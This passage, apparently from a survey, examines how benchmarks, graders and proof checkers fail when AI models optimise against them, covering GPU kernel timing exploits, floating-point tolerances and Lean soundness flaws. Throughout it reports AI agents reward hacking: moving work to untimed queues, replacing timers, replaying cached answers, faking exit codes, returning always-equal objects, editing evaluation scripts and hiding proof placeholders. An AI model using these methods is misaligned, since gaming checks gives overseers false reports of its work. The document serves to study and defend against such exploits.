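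Varied inputs work best with a reference that is more precise than the programs under test. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) reports that benchmark tolerances are typically 10 to 1,000 times larger than the errors of the programs they check. Its test, which uses varied inputs and a 64-bit reference, caught all 9 faulty programs and passed all 15 correct ones. This set of 24 is small and purpose-built, so the result shows that the approach can work but is weak evidence of its error rate on other programs.

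A grader still needs an error tolerance. One way to set it is to measure the spread among correct runs. Lin and colleagues run their reference repeatedly on random inputs and add a 25% margin to the absolute tolerance those runs require. *MKEvolve* (2026), another system for generating GPU kernels, applies the idea to every intermediate step. It found that, for chains of 16-bit operations, any fixed tolerance on the final output either rejected correct results or missed bugs.

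The other option is to derive the tolerance from the computation. Shah and Shrestha (2026), in *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, set the absolute tolerance for a sum of N terms at about

a ≈ 4ε√N × scale,

where ε is the relative precision of the format and the scale reflects the size of the values. The square root appears because some roundings go up and others down, so they partly cancel. For 10,000 terms in 32-bit arithmetic, the tolerance is about 0.00005 times the scale. This needs no collection of correct programs to learn from. It describes typical rounding rather than the worst case, however, and when every rounding goes the same way, as in counting by ones, the error can grow in proportion to N.

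Shah and Shrestha then audited 2,638 GPU kernels that a public system had already accepted. They found that 62.1% broke at least one of their rules and 39.5% failed in ways that no choice of tolerance could excuse. The most common fault was returning an ordinary number where the correct answer is infinity or NaN, which can hide a failure during training. Without that check, the two figures fall to 42.9% and 8.7%. Shah and Shrestha defend the check, even if the programmers never meant to handle such inputs, because each kernel was supposed to be a drop-in replacement for specific software that does handle them. The audit measures how often a loose grader passes faulty work, much of which may be honest error.

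### Proofs about exact numbers

Rounding can still be a problem when researchers use a proof instead of choosing test inputs and tolerances. For an image classifier, they often try to prove robustness, which means that every image within a given distance of the original gets the same label. Most verifiers prove this for a network that calculates with real numbers, but the network that people actually run has to round.

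In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested 32 images from each of two datasets on five implementations of the same calculations, for a total of 320 cases. They had adjusted the brightness of the images until the verifier could only just prove the network robust, so that a rounding error could change the result. In 82 cases, they found a nearby image that received a different label even though the verifier had declared the network robust there. All five implementations were vulnerable, and one that used a faster but less accurate algorithm accounted for 32 of the 82 failures.

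This suggests adding a safety margin, such as proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999. Jia and Rinard object that such a margin provides no guarantee, and that someone who controls the network can magnify its floating-point errors. That is a realistic concern if a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outsider.

Szász and colleagues built networks that behave differently depending on where they run. Hidden parts of these networks compute sums like 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, whose results reveal the precision or the order of addition. This is an observation leak, because the mathematical description of a network includes neither. On the same software and graphics processor, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten and 0.11% one at a time. Every verifier they tested missed both the network that responded to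 precision and the hardest order-dependent one, although none of the eight test environments triggered that second network's bad behaviour.

One response is to verify the program code, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight general-purpose tools on 912 examples. On average, the tools gave correct verdicts on 11% and incorrect ones on 3%. Rounding can change the behavior of even a single function. Softsign, x/(1 + |x|), should never fall as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it equals 0.9375 at x = 15 and slightly less just above 15.

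A second response is to calculate how much error rounding can introduce. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) starts from certifiers that declare a network robust up to a distance d if M > Ld for every rival to the network's highest output. The margin M is the gap between the highest output and the rival, and L is a limit on how fast that gap can change with the input. L is usually an overestimate, so it might leave enough room for rounding errors.

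For normally trained networks, that hope was roughly right. Murray found false certificates only at distances of about two millionths or less, and none for the test images at the usual distances. Murray then added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and removed its effect in the next layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel out, but in floating point, adding the million rounds away part of the original values, just as the 1 was lost when added to 2048. The network's accuracy hardly changed, yet at least 24 of its 9,549 certificates were false. In a similar network for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, at least 7.9% were false.

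Murray's fix requires M > Ld + E, where E limits the effect of rounding for every input within the distance d. The new certifier rejected all the known counterexamples, and the extra requirement had little effect on five of six models. On the CIFAR-10 model, however, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell from 36% to 17%. Measuring the network's actual rounding errors with a 64-bit run raised it to 27.5%. In 16-bit arithmetic, the method certified nothing. This limits its use for current AI, because bfloat16, a 16-bit format with even fewer digits than the one Murray tested, was the most common format among the problems that Lin and colleagues drew from 124 AI models.

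## Clocks and grading programs

A benchmark for GPU kernels scores speed as well as correctness. The speed score assumes that the timer measures how long a program takes to do its work. This assumption can fail because the CPU hands work to the GPU and carries on, so the timer can stop before the GPU has finished. Several AI systems have written programs that appeared fast on the timer but were not.

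Graders of ordinary code rely on a similar assumption, that a number, the result of a comparison or a line in a file shows that the tests passed. An agent's code can sometimes produce these without passing any tests.

### How a benchmark times a GPU kernel

The main processor puts work into a queue, which NVIDIA's CUDA software calls a stream, and the graphics processor (GPU) carries out the work in each queue in order. A grader that read an ordinary clock just before and after launching a GPU kernel would mostly measure how long it takes to put work in the queue. Benchmarks therefore place markers in the queue before and after the GPU kernel. The GPU records the time when it reaches each marker, and the difference is the running time.

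Even a sound timer gives slightly different readings from run to run. In SOL-ExecBench, Lin and colleagues fix the chip's clock speed, run each program 10 times to warm up, then average three trials of 50 timed runs. Before each timed run, they clear the cache, a small, fast memory that could still hold useful data from the previous run, and copy the inputs to a new location.

In *CUDA-L1*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write faster GPU kernels. The reward depended on the speed-up, which is the reference program's running time divided by the new program's. They ran the two programs in random order for 30 minutes and repeated any measured speed-up above threefold on a second GPU. Precautions like these reduce random error, but they don't help if the timer leaves out part of the work, because it will leave out the same part on every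 run and every GPU.

### Work outside the timed queue

A program may create extra queues, and the graphics processor can work on several at once. This is a legitimate way to save time. But KernelBench, the benchmark that Li and colleagues used, placed both of its markers in the main queue. Suppose the reference program takes 10 milliseconds, and a new program spends half a millisecond moving the same job to a second queue. (The numbers are invented.)

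| Time | Main queue | Second queue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | Start marker, then the handover | Empty |
| 0.5 ms | End marker | Work begins |
| 10.5 ms | Empty | Work ends |
| After 10.5 ms | The grader compares the answers | Empty |

The timer reads 0.5 milliseconds, a 20-fold speed-up, although the new program finishes slightly later than the reference program would have. The grader waits for both queues before it compares the answers, so the new program passes the correctness check, but by then the graphics processor has already recorded the end time. This is a scoring leak because two programs that do the same work and finish at the same moment get different scores depending on which queue they use.

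In their first implementation, Li and colleagues found that 82 of 250 generated programs (32.8%) used this gap, and the overall speed-up appeared to be 18-fold. They concluded that instructions in the prompt would not be enough, so they changed the grader. It now makes the main queue wait for all the others before it reaches the end marker. With this change, the reading in the example above would be 10.5 milliseconds. Their final results are much lower, with an average speed-up of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

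A large speed-up does not prove cheating, though. One KernelBench task multiplies a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere except along its diagonal, by an ordinary one. The reference program performs the full multiplication, zeros included. The trained model's program only multiplied each row of the ordinary matrix by the matching diagonal entry, and ran 64 times faster.

A physical limit is a better warning sign than the size of the speed-up. Lin and colleagues calculate a minimum running time for each problem,

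T = max(operations ÷ peak calculation rate, bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Their graphics processor can move 8 terabytes a second, so a program that has to move 8 gigabytes needs at least a millisecond. A reading below that minimum prompts an inspection but doesn't prove cheating, because the calculation ignores the values in the data and may miss honest shortcuts like the one for diagonal matrices. The check also misses exploits that make a slow program look only moderately fast, since their readings stay above the minimum.

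### What the rejected programs did

Lin and colleagues ran a system of AI agents on all their problems and rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the program did | Rejected submissions |
|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than the task specified | 259 |
| Replaced functions such as the timer | 134 |
| Put work in a queue that the timer did not cover | 100 |
| Replayed a stored answer | 67 |
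| Used a rarer method | 29 |

The largest group exploited the tolerance for rounding errors. The other 330 submissions, about 8% of the total, mostly interfered with the timing or avoided repeating the work. These counts cover only what the benchmark's checks caught.

A submission can replace the timer because Python lets a program swap out functions while it runs, and the submission can reach the functions that time it. The replacement can report any running time. The benchmark now checks that its critical functions are at the same memory addresses before and after each submission runs.

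Because a benchmark runs the same program many times, the program can do the calculation once, during the correctness check, and return a saved copy of the answer whenever the timer is running. Some programs identified an input by its memory address, so Lin and colleagues shift the data by 256 bytes on every run. Li and colleagues also saw programs return saved answers, a few of which passed even for new inputs because they fell within the error tolerance.

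Another method delays the work until the timing has ended. The program returns an object that looks like an array of results but calculates nothing until the grader compares it with the correct answer. Users on GitHub spotted this in Li and colleagues' programs. Both benchmarks now accept only ordinary arrays, and Li and colleagues also check that the array's memory exists before they stop the timer.

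Lin and colleagues describe one case that could easily have been a mistake. GPUs can record a series of operations and replay it with little overhead. In this case the GPU kernel ran during the recording but was not included in it. The first run therefore gave the right answer, but the timed replays did nothing, so the score is meaningless whether this was an exploit or a mistake. Lin and colleagues classify it as an exploit, but the cause was a single setting that the program failed to pass on, and an honest programmer might make the same error.

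Lin and colleagues ban extra queues, which also stops honest programs from using them, although they think this matters little for the heavy calculations in language models. A language model reads the source code of every submission, but some submissions contained compiled code disguised as text, which no one can check by reading the source. People still review any program that might become the new baseline.

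### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known public case came in February 2025, when Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes GPU kernels using language models and evolutionary search. The newsletter Import AI (2025) quotes the company's claim of speed-ups "as high as 10—100x" over standard software. Outside analysts could not confirm these speed-ups. According to an update to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that its system had sometimes bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the grader.

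Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes a common exploit that also involves memory. The submitted program does nothing, but the grader looks for the program's output in a region of memory that still holds the reference program's answer, and so compares the correct answer with itself. This works because a computer usually doesn't erase memory when one part of a program releases it and another receives it, although programmers tend to think of a new array as empty.

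Sakana's researchers later built a more robust benchmark, described in Lange and colleagues' *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025). It tests GPU kernels under more varied conditions and covers the backward pass, the part of the calculation needed to train neural networks. The paper also includes examples of the cheating programs. The cheating caused the company some embarrassment, but outsiders caught it within days because they could run the programs themselves.

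### Timing from outside

Most of these exploits depend on the timer being close to the program it times. *RealisticTritonBench* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) moves the timer further away. Its 31 tasks come from changes that developers made to three widely used AI frameworks. Each new GPU kernel goes into the complete framework, which then runs a language model. A separate process sends requests to the model and measures the response times.

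Moving work to another queue gains nothing. If the response waits for that work, the timer includes it, and if the response goes out without it, the response is likely to be wrong. The GPU kernel also cannot replace the timer's functions, because they belong to a different process. A stored answer should soon cause errors, since the model calls the GPU kernel thousands of times with changing data. These arguments are based on the benchmark's design, and Huang and colleagues did not measure how well it withstands an agent that is trying to cheat.

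Testing the whole system also shows problems that tests of single GPU kernels miss. On average, the five AI models in the study passed all the unit tests on 43% of tasks, but only 19% of their attempts met the full standard, which also required the language model to stay accurate and fast.

The disadvantage is that small improvements are harder to measure. If a GPU kernel accounts for 5% of the response time, doubling its speed saves only 2.5% of the total. Huang and colleagues allow a slowdown of up to 2% for ordinary variation, so a good kernel may be hard to tell from a mediocre one.

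*CANN Bench* (Gao, Pan and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for Huawei's AI chips, starts a fresh process for every operation it tests so that stored results cannot carry over. It times runs with the chip's own profiling software and rejects a run if that software is no longer trustworthy. A program earns credit for speed only if the benchmark can attribute the measured work to the submitted code. For the planned leaderboard, 80 of the 100 test cases for each operation will stay secret. The benchmark can also repeat a correctness check with fresh inputs, which would expose many stored answers, but this is off by default. It also restricts extra queues because it cannot yet reliably monitor all of them.

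### What "the tests passed" means

Graders for ordinary code usually depend less on timing, but they also rely on low-level signals. When a program finishes, it gives the operating system a number called its exit status, and zero means success. A simple grader runs the tests and treats a zero as evidence that they ran to the end, although it shows only that some process ended with that number.

An equality check can mislead a grader in a similar way. In Python, an object can define its own equality check, so a test that compares the agent's answer with the correct one may run code that the agent wrote. Files are a third weak point, because a testing tool may read its settings from the folder where the agent works, or write its results there.

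Anthropic reported exploits of all three kinds in November 2025, in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Its researchers gave a model information about such exploits, then trained it on real coding tasks they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to end the test process early with a status of zero, to return an object that counted as equal to anything, and to alter a file that controls how the testing tool reports its results. The experiment shows that training will reinforce these exploits, but because the researchers supplied the information, it provides little evidence of how often a model would discover them unaided.

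Agents cheat on coding tasks even without such preparation. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking, found explicit reward hacking by both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. METR found unusually high rates of it on its research engineering tasks, especially with OpenAI's o3 model. According to *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench Reward Hacking Results*, the easiest task to hack asked the agent to make a script run faster.

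Each of the three weak points has a simple remedy. A grader can count the tests that ran instead of relying on the exit status. It can require values to be plain numbers or text before comparing them, much as the GPU benchmarks require ordinary arrays. It can also keep its settings and results in a folder that the agent cannot change.

### An experiment with locked graders

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tests what happens when an agent can edit its own grader. The agent is asked to improve a machine-learning model, and its folder contains the training script, the data and the evaluation script that calculates the score. The three tasks are predicting credit risk, classifying small images, and deciding whether a sentence is positive or negative.

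An agent can cheat by changing the evaluation script or by letting the training script read the test data. Atinafu and Cohen defend against the first method by calculating the score with a clean copy of the evaluation code, stored outside the agent's folder. They defend against the second by blocking access to the test data during training. They compared four arrangements, using scripted attacks that tried both methods in every run.

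| Arrangement | Changing the evaluation script | Reading the test data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Always worked | Always worked |
| Clean copy of the evaluation code | Never worked | Always worked |
| Test data blocked | Always worked | Never worked |
| Both defences | Never worked | Never worked |

The results were the same for both language models, with 120 runs per model for each arrangement. These results confirm that both defences work as designed and that neither can replace the other.

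Atinafu and Cohen then ran agents told only to improve the score. These agents tried to change the evaluation in half of all runs and never tried to read the test data. Without a clean copy of the evaluation code, half of all runs ended with a compromised score, often well above the true one. Keeping a clean copy reduced this to zero by design, since the system then reports the trusted score whatever the agent has done to the script.

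The figure of one half needs some caution because any change to the evaluation script counted as an attempt, even a harmless or clumsy edit. The figure also pools two types of agent, so it would be exactly one half if one type always edited the script and the other never did. Both language models, TinyLlama and a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, are small and old by current standards. The monitoring recorded no attempts to read the test data, but it can miss files that an agent opens through a separate process.

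The clean copy increased the median running time by 25 to 31% for these agents. For a control agent that changed nothing, both defences together added only about 2%. Atinafu and Cohen attribute the difference to the extra evaluations that active agents trigger. The control runs produced no false alarms. However, in 11 of the 240 runs without any defence, the reported score differed from the trusted one for benign reasons, so treating every difference as cheating would have flagged an agent that changed nothing.

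### Whether each fix invites the next exploit

Some of this evidence suggests that fixing graders is an endless task. Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, trained models to write GPU kernels and scored each correct program as

S = 0.3 + reference time ÷ program's time,

with zero for an incorrect one. Their first, smaller models often copied the reference program, which is correct by definition and would score about 1.3. The training method makes this worse. It generates 16 attempts at a task, subtracts their average score from each and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 attempts fail and one copies the reference, the copy's adjusted score is √15, or nearly 4, however small its original score was. Training then pushes the model strongly towards copying.

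Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model that could write correct GPU kernels by itself. It avoided the hard part in a different way, by rewriting the simple operations in a task and leaving the expensive ones, which were the ones worth improving, to the existing software. They then adopted a stricter rule that gives zero to any answer that calls that software's standard operations.

Live competitions have a similar problem. *We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat. KernelGuard* describes a system that combines fixed rules, checks for physically impossible speeds and a language model that looks for new exploits. The system turns the language model's high-confidence findings into new rules. After the organisers introduced it, the share of hacked submissions in three competitions fell from 3.45% (4,889 of 141,800) to 0.37% (152 of 40,998), though neither figure includes undetected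 hacks. Automated repair, such as the loops that Zhong and colleagues propose, can make patching faster, but somebody or something still has to find each exploit.

Some fixes remove a whole class of exploits. An agent that replaces the timer, fakes an exit status or edits a results file has to reach part of the grader. If the grader runs elsewhere from a clean copy and accepts only plain data, all of these attacks fail, including versions that nobody has thought of yet. The data must be plain because an object that defines its own equality check would run the agent's code inside the grader when compared. If the grader is only a second process on the same machine, the separation depends on the operating system keeping the agent out.

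Separating the grader from the agent does not stop the agent from satisfying an untampered grader in an unintended way. Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks could still use the test data when the evaluation ran from a clean copy of the code. The stronger model in *Kevin* produced correct answers, and a perfectly accurate timer on a separate machine would have given it the same score. A separate grader would also pass a wrong answer that fell within the tolerance. The objection is right about these cases, where designers have to keep improving the task and the score. It is a much weaker argument against moving the grader, because moving it leaves designers with fewer kinds of exploit to find.

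## Proof checkers

When the task is to prove a theorem, the grader can be a proof checker, a program that tests whether every step of a formal proof follows from fixed rules of logic. It has no timer that an AI system could replace, and it allows no margin of error. This makes Lean, the proof checker most widely used in AI work, an attractive source of training rewards. But the verdict that a proof is correct depends on several layers of software, and AI systems have sometimes obtained that verdict without a proof.

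### From proof text to proof kernel

A Lean user states a theorem and then writes a proof, usually as a series of commands called tactics. A tactic might simplify an equation, split the argument into cases or search a library for a useful result. Lean's outer layer runs the tactics and translates the text into a proof term, a long expression that spells out every inference. The proof kernel then checks it.

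The check resembles the type check that stops a program from storing a word in a variable meant for a number. In Lean, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. A proof that A implies B is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. If h is such a function and a is a proof of A, the proof kernel accepts h(a) as a proof of B. If a proves something else, the kernel rejects h(a). The kernel also has rules for calculation, under which 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number, and rules for defining new types.

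This design reduces the amount of software that has to be correct. A tactic can be faulty, because the proof kernel should reject any invalid proof term the tactic produces. For the same reason, it shouldn't matter who or what wrote the proof. If a grader gives 1 point for an accepted proof and 0 for anything else, proving the theorem seems to be the only way to earn the point.

Proof checking can go wrong in three ways. The formal statement may not match what its author meant, the software around the proof kernel may report success when the kernel has not accepted the proof, or the kernel may accept an invalid proof term.

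### Statements that say something else

Lean can establish that a statement follows from the axioms, but not that it is the intended statement. Many mistakes come from small conventions. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there and 2 − 3 equals 0. The harmless-looking claim that (n − 1) + 1 = n is therefore false for n = 0, where the left side equals 1. Contradictory conditions, by contrast, make a theorem trivial to prove. The assumption that a real number has a negative square implies every conclusion, so a system can prove a theorem with that assumption without doing the intended work.

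*DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025) describes faults of this kind in two collections of test problems. ProverBench, which DeepSeek released with its theorem-proving model, contained several false or vacuously true problems. The older miniF2F existed in many versions, each with different corrections.

Open-ended questions are even harder to pose. The documentation for Lean's *Comparator*, a tool for checking untrusted proofs, gives an example in which the solver must supply a statement equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. The questioner wants "true" or "false", but the solver can supply the hypothesis itself and prove the equivalence in one step. The documentation therefore calls for an additional check, possibly by a person, whenever a solver fills in part of the problem.

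A correct statement may also cover less than its readers assume. *Who watches the watchers* (2026) describes lean-zip, a compression program that ten AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. The proof did not cover Lean's runtime, the software that manages memory while a Lean program runs, and a flaw there still made lean-zip crash.

### DeepSeek-Prover-V2

At the end of April 2025, DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had solved 49 problems in PutnamBench, a collection drawn from a university mathematics competition, which was a large improvement on earlier systems. On 1 May, Wang Jingting pointed out that two proofs in the paper's appendix seemed to prove nothing of substance. Both relied on a command that searches Lean's library for a useful result.

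Other users investigated the same day in *DeepSeek-Prover V2* (2025), a thread Andy Jiang had started on Lean's forum. Pietro Monticone confirmed that the two proofs were incomplete and found another among DeepSeek's published miniF2F solutions. Auguste Poiroux had just checked all of those solutions and found no problems, but then realised that the check depended on a warning that Lean was not giving.

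When the search command finds nothing, it fills the gap with "sorry", a placeholder that lets people work on unfinished proofs. Lean normally warns when a proof contains "sorry". According to Rute, version 4.9.0, which DeepSeek used, gave no warning and never passed the theorem to the proof kernel if the proof also contained a certain jump between levels of types. DeepSeek's grader found no warning, so it counted the proof as correct. The flaw was in Lean's outer layer, and newer versions had already fixed it.

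Rute counted at least three affected proofs, one in miniF2F and two Putnam solutions from the smaller, 7-billion-parameter version of the model. Thomas Zhu put the effect on the miniF2F validation score at 0.4%. DeepSeek had not yet published its Putnam solutions, and Rute suspected they contained more cases.

The users disagreed about how to describe this. Rute at first described it as an AI agent finding and exploiting a subtle bug in Lean. Patrick Massot replied that the main fault was DeepSeek's failure to check that the proof kernel had accepted the proofs. Zhu thought it took little skill, because a model needs to write the command only once for training to reward it. Rute wondered why the model had not then used the command everywhere. This may be because the flaw hid the placeholder only in some proofs, so the command would often have gone unrewarded.

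In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu later audited 635 published miniF2F proofs, 438 from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. They found no placeholders. All of DeepSeek's proofs and 186 of Kimina's used only Lean's standard axioms, while Kimina's other 11 also trusted Lean's compiler. These results are reassuring about most of the published proofs, but they don't explain the incomplete one that Monticone found, since the audit included the validation problems. DeepSeek may have replaced that proof, or the audit may have missed it.

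The same audit found more problems with the statements. An automatic comparison of meanings suggested that 15.2% of the formal statements in DeepSeek's miniF2F test set did not match the original problems. A rate based on experts' judgements was within 1.2 percentage points of this, although the two methods may have flagged different problems. A third developer's "released proofs" were the benchmark's own statements with placeholders instead of proofs.

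Graders still missed placeholders after 2025. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) reports that the smaller DeepSeek model wrote a proof that compiled and passed a checking server's search for the word "sorry". A list of the proof's axioms revealed the placeholder.

*LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that such gaps led to severe reward hacking during training. The grader checked that a proof compiled and that the theorem's definition was unchanged, but it let the model edit everything around that definition, since legitimate proofs often need extra definitions. The developers added a program that parses each proof and inspects it for cheating. They then resumed training from step 80, and the cheating largely stopped.

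*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) recommends that developers use the strictest available checks for training rewards as well as final evaluations. Strict checks take longer, but a commenter on Rute's list argued that running them costs less than fixing the problem after a large training run.

### Proofs of False

The usual way to demonstrate a flaw in a proof kernel is to make it accept a proof of False, a statement that should have no proof. One such proof makes every statement provable. If P and "not P" both hold, then "P or Q" holds for any statement Q, because P holds. Since "not P" also holds, Q must hold.

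In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found such a flaw with help from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Lean allows definitions whose contents are hidden from later proofs, and the proof kernel did not check these hidden contents for undefined variables. According to Lean's release notes (2026) for version 4.32.1, which fixed the flaw on 22 July, an attacker would need a malicious program running in the same process as the proof kernel. A Lean proof can include such a program, because tactics are ordinary code. But such a program already had simpler ways to get a false theorem accepted, so the flaw added little risk. The flaw did not bypass Comparator, which keeps the submitted code away from the final check.

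A more serious flaw became public three days later, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Kumar's proof contained no placeholder, and Lean accepted it. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of False and reported the flaw. Lean's developers produced a fix within about an hour and released it as version 4.32.2.

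This was a demonstration, not an AI system deceiving its users. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), Kumar used the flaw to help launch a company whose product relies on a different proof checker, and anyone who reviewed the proof could tell it was cheating.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, explains the flaw in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026). Lean lets users define one type inside another. For example, a tree can be a node with a list of smaller trees. The proof kernel converts such a definition into a simpler form. Any unused argument in the definition disappeared during the conversion, so the kernel never checked it. Lean's outer layer would have rejected the faulty argument, but a program can send a definition straight to the kernel.

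According to Lean's notes on the fix (2026), this flaw also worked against Comparator, because separating the checker from the submitted code does not help if the exported proof itself exploits the checker. The disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language. Nanoda checked the argument that Lean's kernel skipped, but accepted the faulty expression there because of an unrelated flaw. A fix for nanoda had come out about a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report about nanoda. Joachim Breitner, who reviewed the fix to Lean, suggested that models had recently become good enough to find this kind of flaw.

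More discoveries followed. In August, Lean fixed three more routes to False, which Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had reported using the company's internal models. Lean's notes for version 4.34.0 (2026) describe all three:

- The proof kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal, and assumed that if a equals b and b equals c, then a equals c. But its equality test misses some equal pairs, so an answer could depend on which questions had come before. An OpenAI agent turned this into two different exploits.
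- When the proof kernel could not tell whether an expression was a statement, it treated the expression as something else instead of rejecting it. This switched off a safeguard.
- Lean keeps a 32-bit count of how many references point to each object in memory. With at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a specially built proof could make the count wrap round, like the impact sensor on the simulated lander. Lean might then reuse memory that the proof kernel still needed.

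The memory flaw is a leak in the strict sense, because Lean's logic has no memory to run out of or counters to overflow. Lean 4.33.1 also required a newer version of GMP, a library for arithmetic on very large whole numbers. According to the release notes for Lean 4.33.1 (2026), older versions of GMP contain bugs that can make Lean give wrong results in rare cases.

Tristan Stérin also searched for such flaws, using Claude agents to look for proofs of False in Lean and Rocq, an older proof checker. These flaws matter mainly for proofs from untrusted sources. All three that Selsam reported need deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt theorems that people have proved honestly in Lean.

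### A short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, the security firm Trail of Bits published a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that fit in a screenshot, and Lean's editor marked it as correct. The flaw was outside the proof kernel. Lean lets a proof run compiled code and trust the answer, which is much faster than having the kernel do the calculation step by step but makes the proof depend on the compiler and on every piece of compiled code it uses.

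Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* describes a behaviour leak in a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition returns an empty text, but its compiled code returned the whole original. Lean could therefore prove both that the result was empty and that it was not, and any theorem follows from that contradiction.

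The company found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 to review code. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory problem about three hours after the report and corrected the remaining mismatch within five days. A list of the proof's axioms would have shown from the start that it relied on a trusted calculation, because Lean records each one as an extra axiom. The 11 Kimina proofs that trusted the compiler may well be correct, but anyone relying on them has to trust more software.

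### Checking a proof that may be dishonest

Lean's manual describes a series of increasingly strict checks. It recommends the strictest whenever a proof might be malicious, and it treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious.

| Check | What it adds |
|---|---|
| Check marks in the editor | The proof kernel accepted the proof, assuming that everything the proof relies on is sound |
| List of axioms | Neither the proof nor the results it uses contain placeholders or unexpected assumptions |
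| Replaying the stored proof | Nobody slipped a theorem into the file without the proof kernel checking it |
| Comparator | The theorem matches a trusted statement, and the submitted code cannot interfere with the final check |

Replaying means sending a finished proof through the proof kernel again. Rute pointed out that replaying alone would not have caught the DeepSeek proofs, because the bad theorems were missing from the file that the replay tool reads. A grader also has to check that the file contains the requested theorem.

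Comparator starts from a challenge file in which a trusted person states the theorem without proving it. The tool compiles the submitted solution inside a sandbox and exports the result as plain data. It then checks that the solution proves the same statement. It also compares every definition the statement uses, so changing the meaning of the theorem's symbols does not help a cheater. It checks that the solution relies only on permitted axioms, and finally the proof kernel checks the exported proof.

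Henrik Böving wrote Comparator at the organisation that develops Lean. In December 2025, Rute still considered it a beta version at best (*Does anyone use Comparator?*, 2025). Its current manual recommends running several independently written checkers whenever a proof may be malicious. The sandbox remains a possible weak point because Comparator has to compile code that may be hostile. The documentation says that Comparator's guarantee depends on the operating system and the hardware, and gives a precaution against a known vulnerability in the sandboxing software.

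### When two checkers are wrong at once

De Moura argues that independent checking still works, because the Collatz disproof needed two distinct flaws in two programs, although users need up-to-date versions of both. Lean's openness supports this argument. Anyone can study the proof kernel or write another checker for the exported proofs, and people outside the project have reported serious flaws that the developers quickly fixed.

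Two checkers are safer than one because a false proof has to get past both. If each independently missed one false proof in a thousand, together they would miss one in a million. That estimate applies only if false proofs turn up at random, and an attacker or an optimiser can search for the few that both checkers accept.

Checkers may also share a flaw. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited the skipped safeguard. Another checker, lean4lean, had the flaw behind the Collatz disproof because its developers had copied that part of the official design. Lean's release notes for version 4.33.0 (2026) list 12 changes to the proof kernel and related code, two of which fixed flaws that affected people using Comparator without an external checker.

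In November 2026, Lean's Kernel Arena, a public comparison of proof checkers, ran 36 entries on 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official checker and nanoda rejected every invalid proof, but several others accepted at least one. The invalid proofs include known types of error, so a perfect score is weaker evidence about flaws that nobody has found. Extra checks need not be slow. On Lean's main mathematical library, the official checker used about 34 minutes of processor time, nanoda 16 minutes and the fastest entry about one minute.

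Another approach is to prove that a checker follows Lean's rules. Lean now ships with two verified checkers, con-leche and con-ron, as well as the partly verified lean4lean. Such a proof should rule out many programming errors, but it leaves open whether the rules themselves are sound.

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) points out that trusting some theorems requires stronger assumptions about Lean's logic than trusting others. For a theorem that a computer-checkable property holds for every whole number, such as that a program does nothing forbidden at any step, it is enough that the logic is consistent, meaning that it cannot prove False. If the program did something forbidden at step 1,000, a finite calculation would prove it and contradict the theorem. Other theorems may require the stronger assumption that the logic proves only true statements.

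In September 2026, two people who work with formal proofs bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max predicts that within a year someone will publish a flawed AI-generated proof that passes Comparator and survives at least 48 hours of attention from experienced Lean users. Max expects models trained on Lean to learn to cheat, and says it is unclear whether all the flaws OpenAI's models found came from deliberate tests or whether the models found some while reward hacking.

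Thomas also expects more flaws and more cheating, but is betting that experts will catch a false proof sooner. The exported proof is plain data, so they can examine it safely in many ways, and a false proof that one tool accepts often behaves strangely in another. For example, when Thomas wrote the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary source code, Lean's outer layer rejected it. This argument is strongest for flaws in Lean itself. Thomas concedes that it applies less to misleading definitions in the trusted challenge file, which every checker would accept as written.

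## Rowhammer and timing side channels

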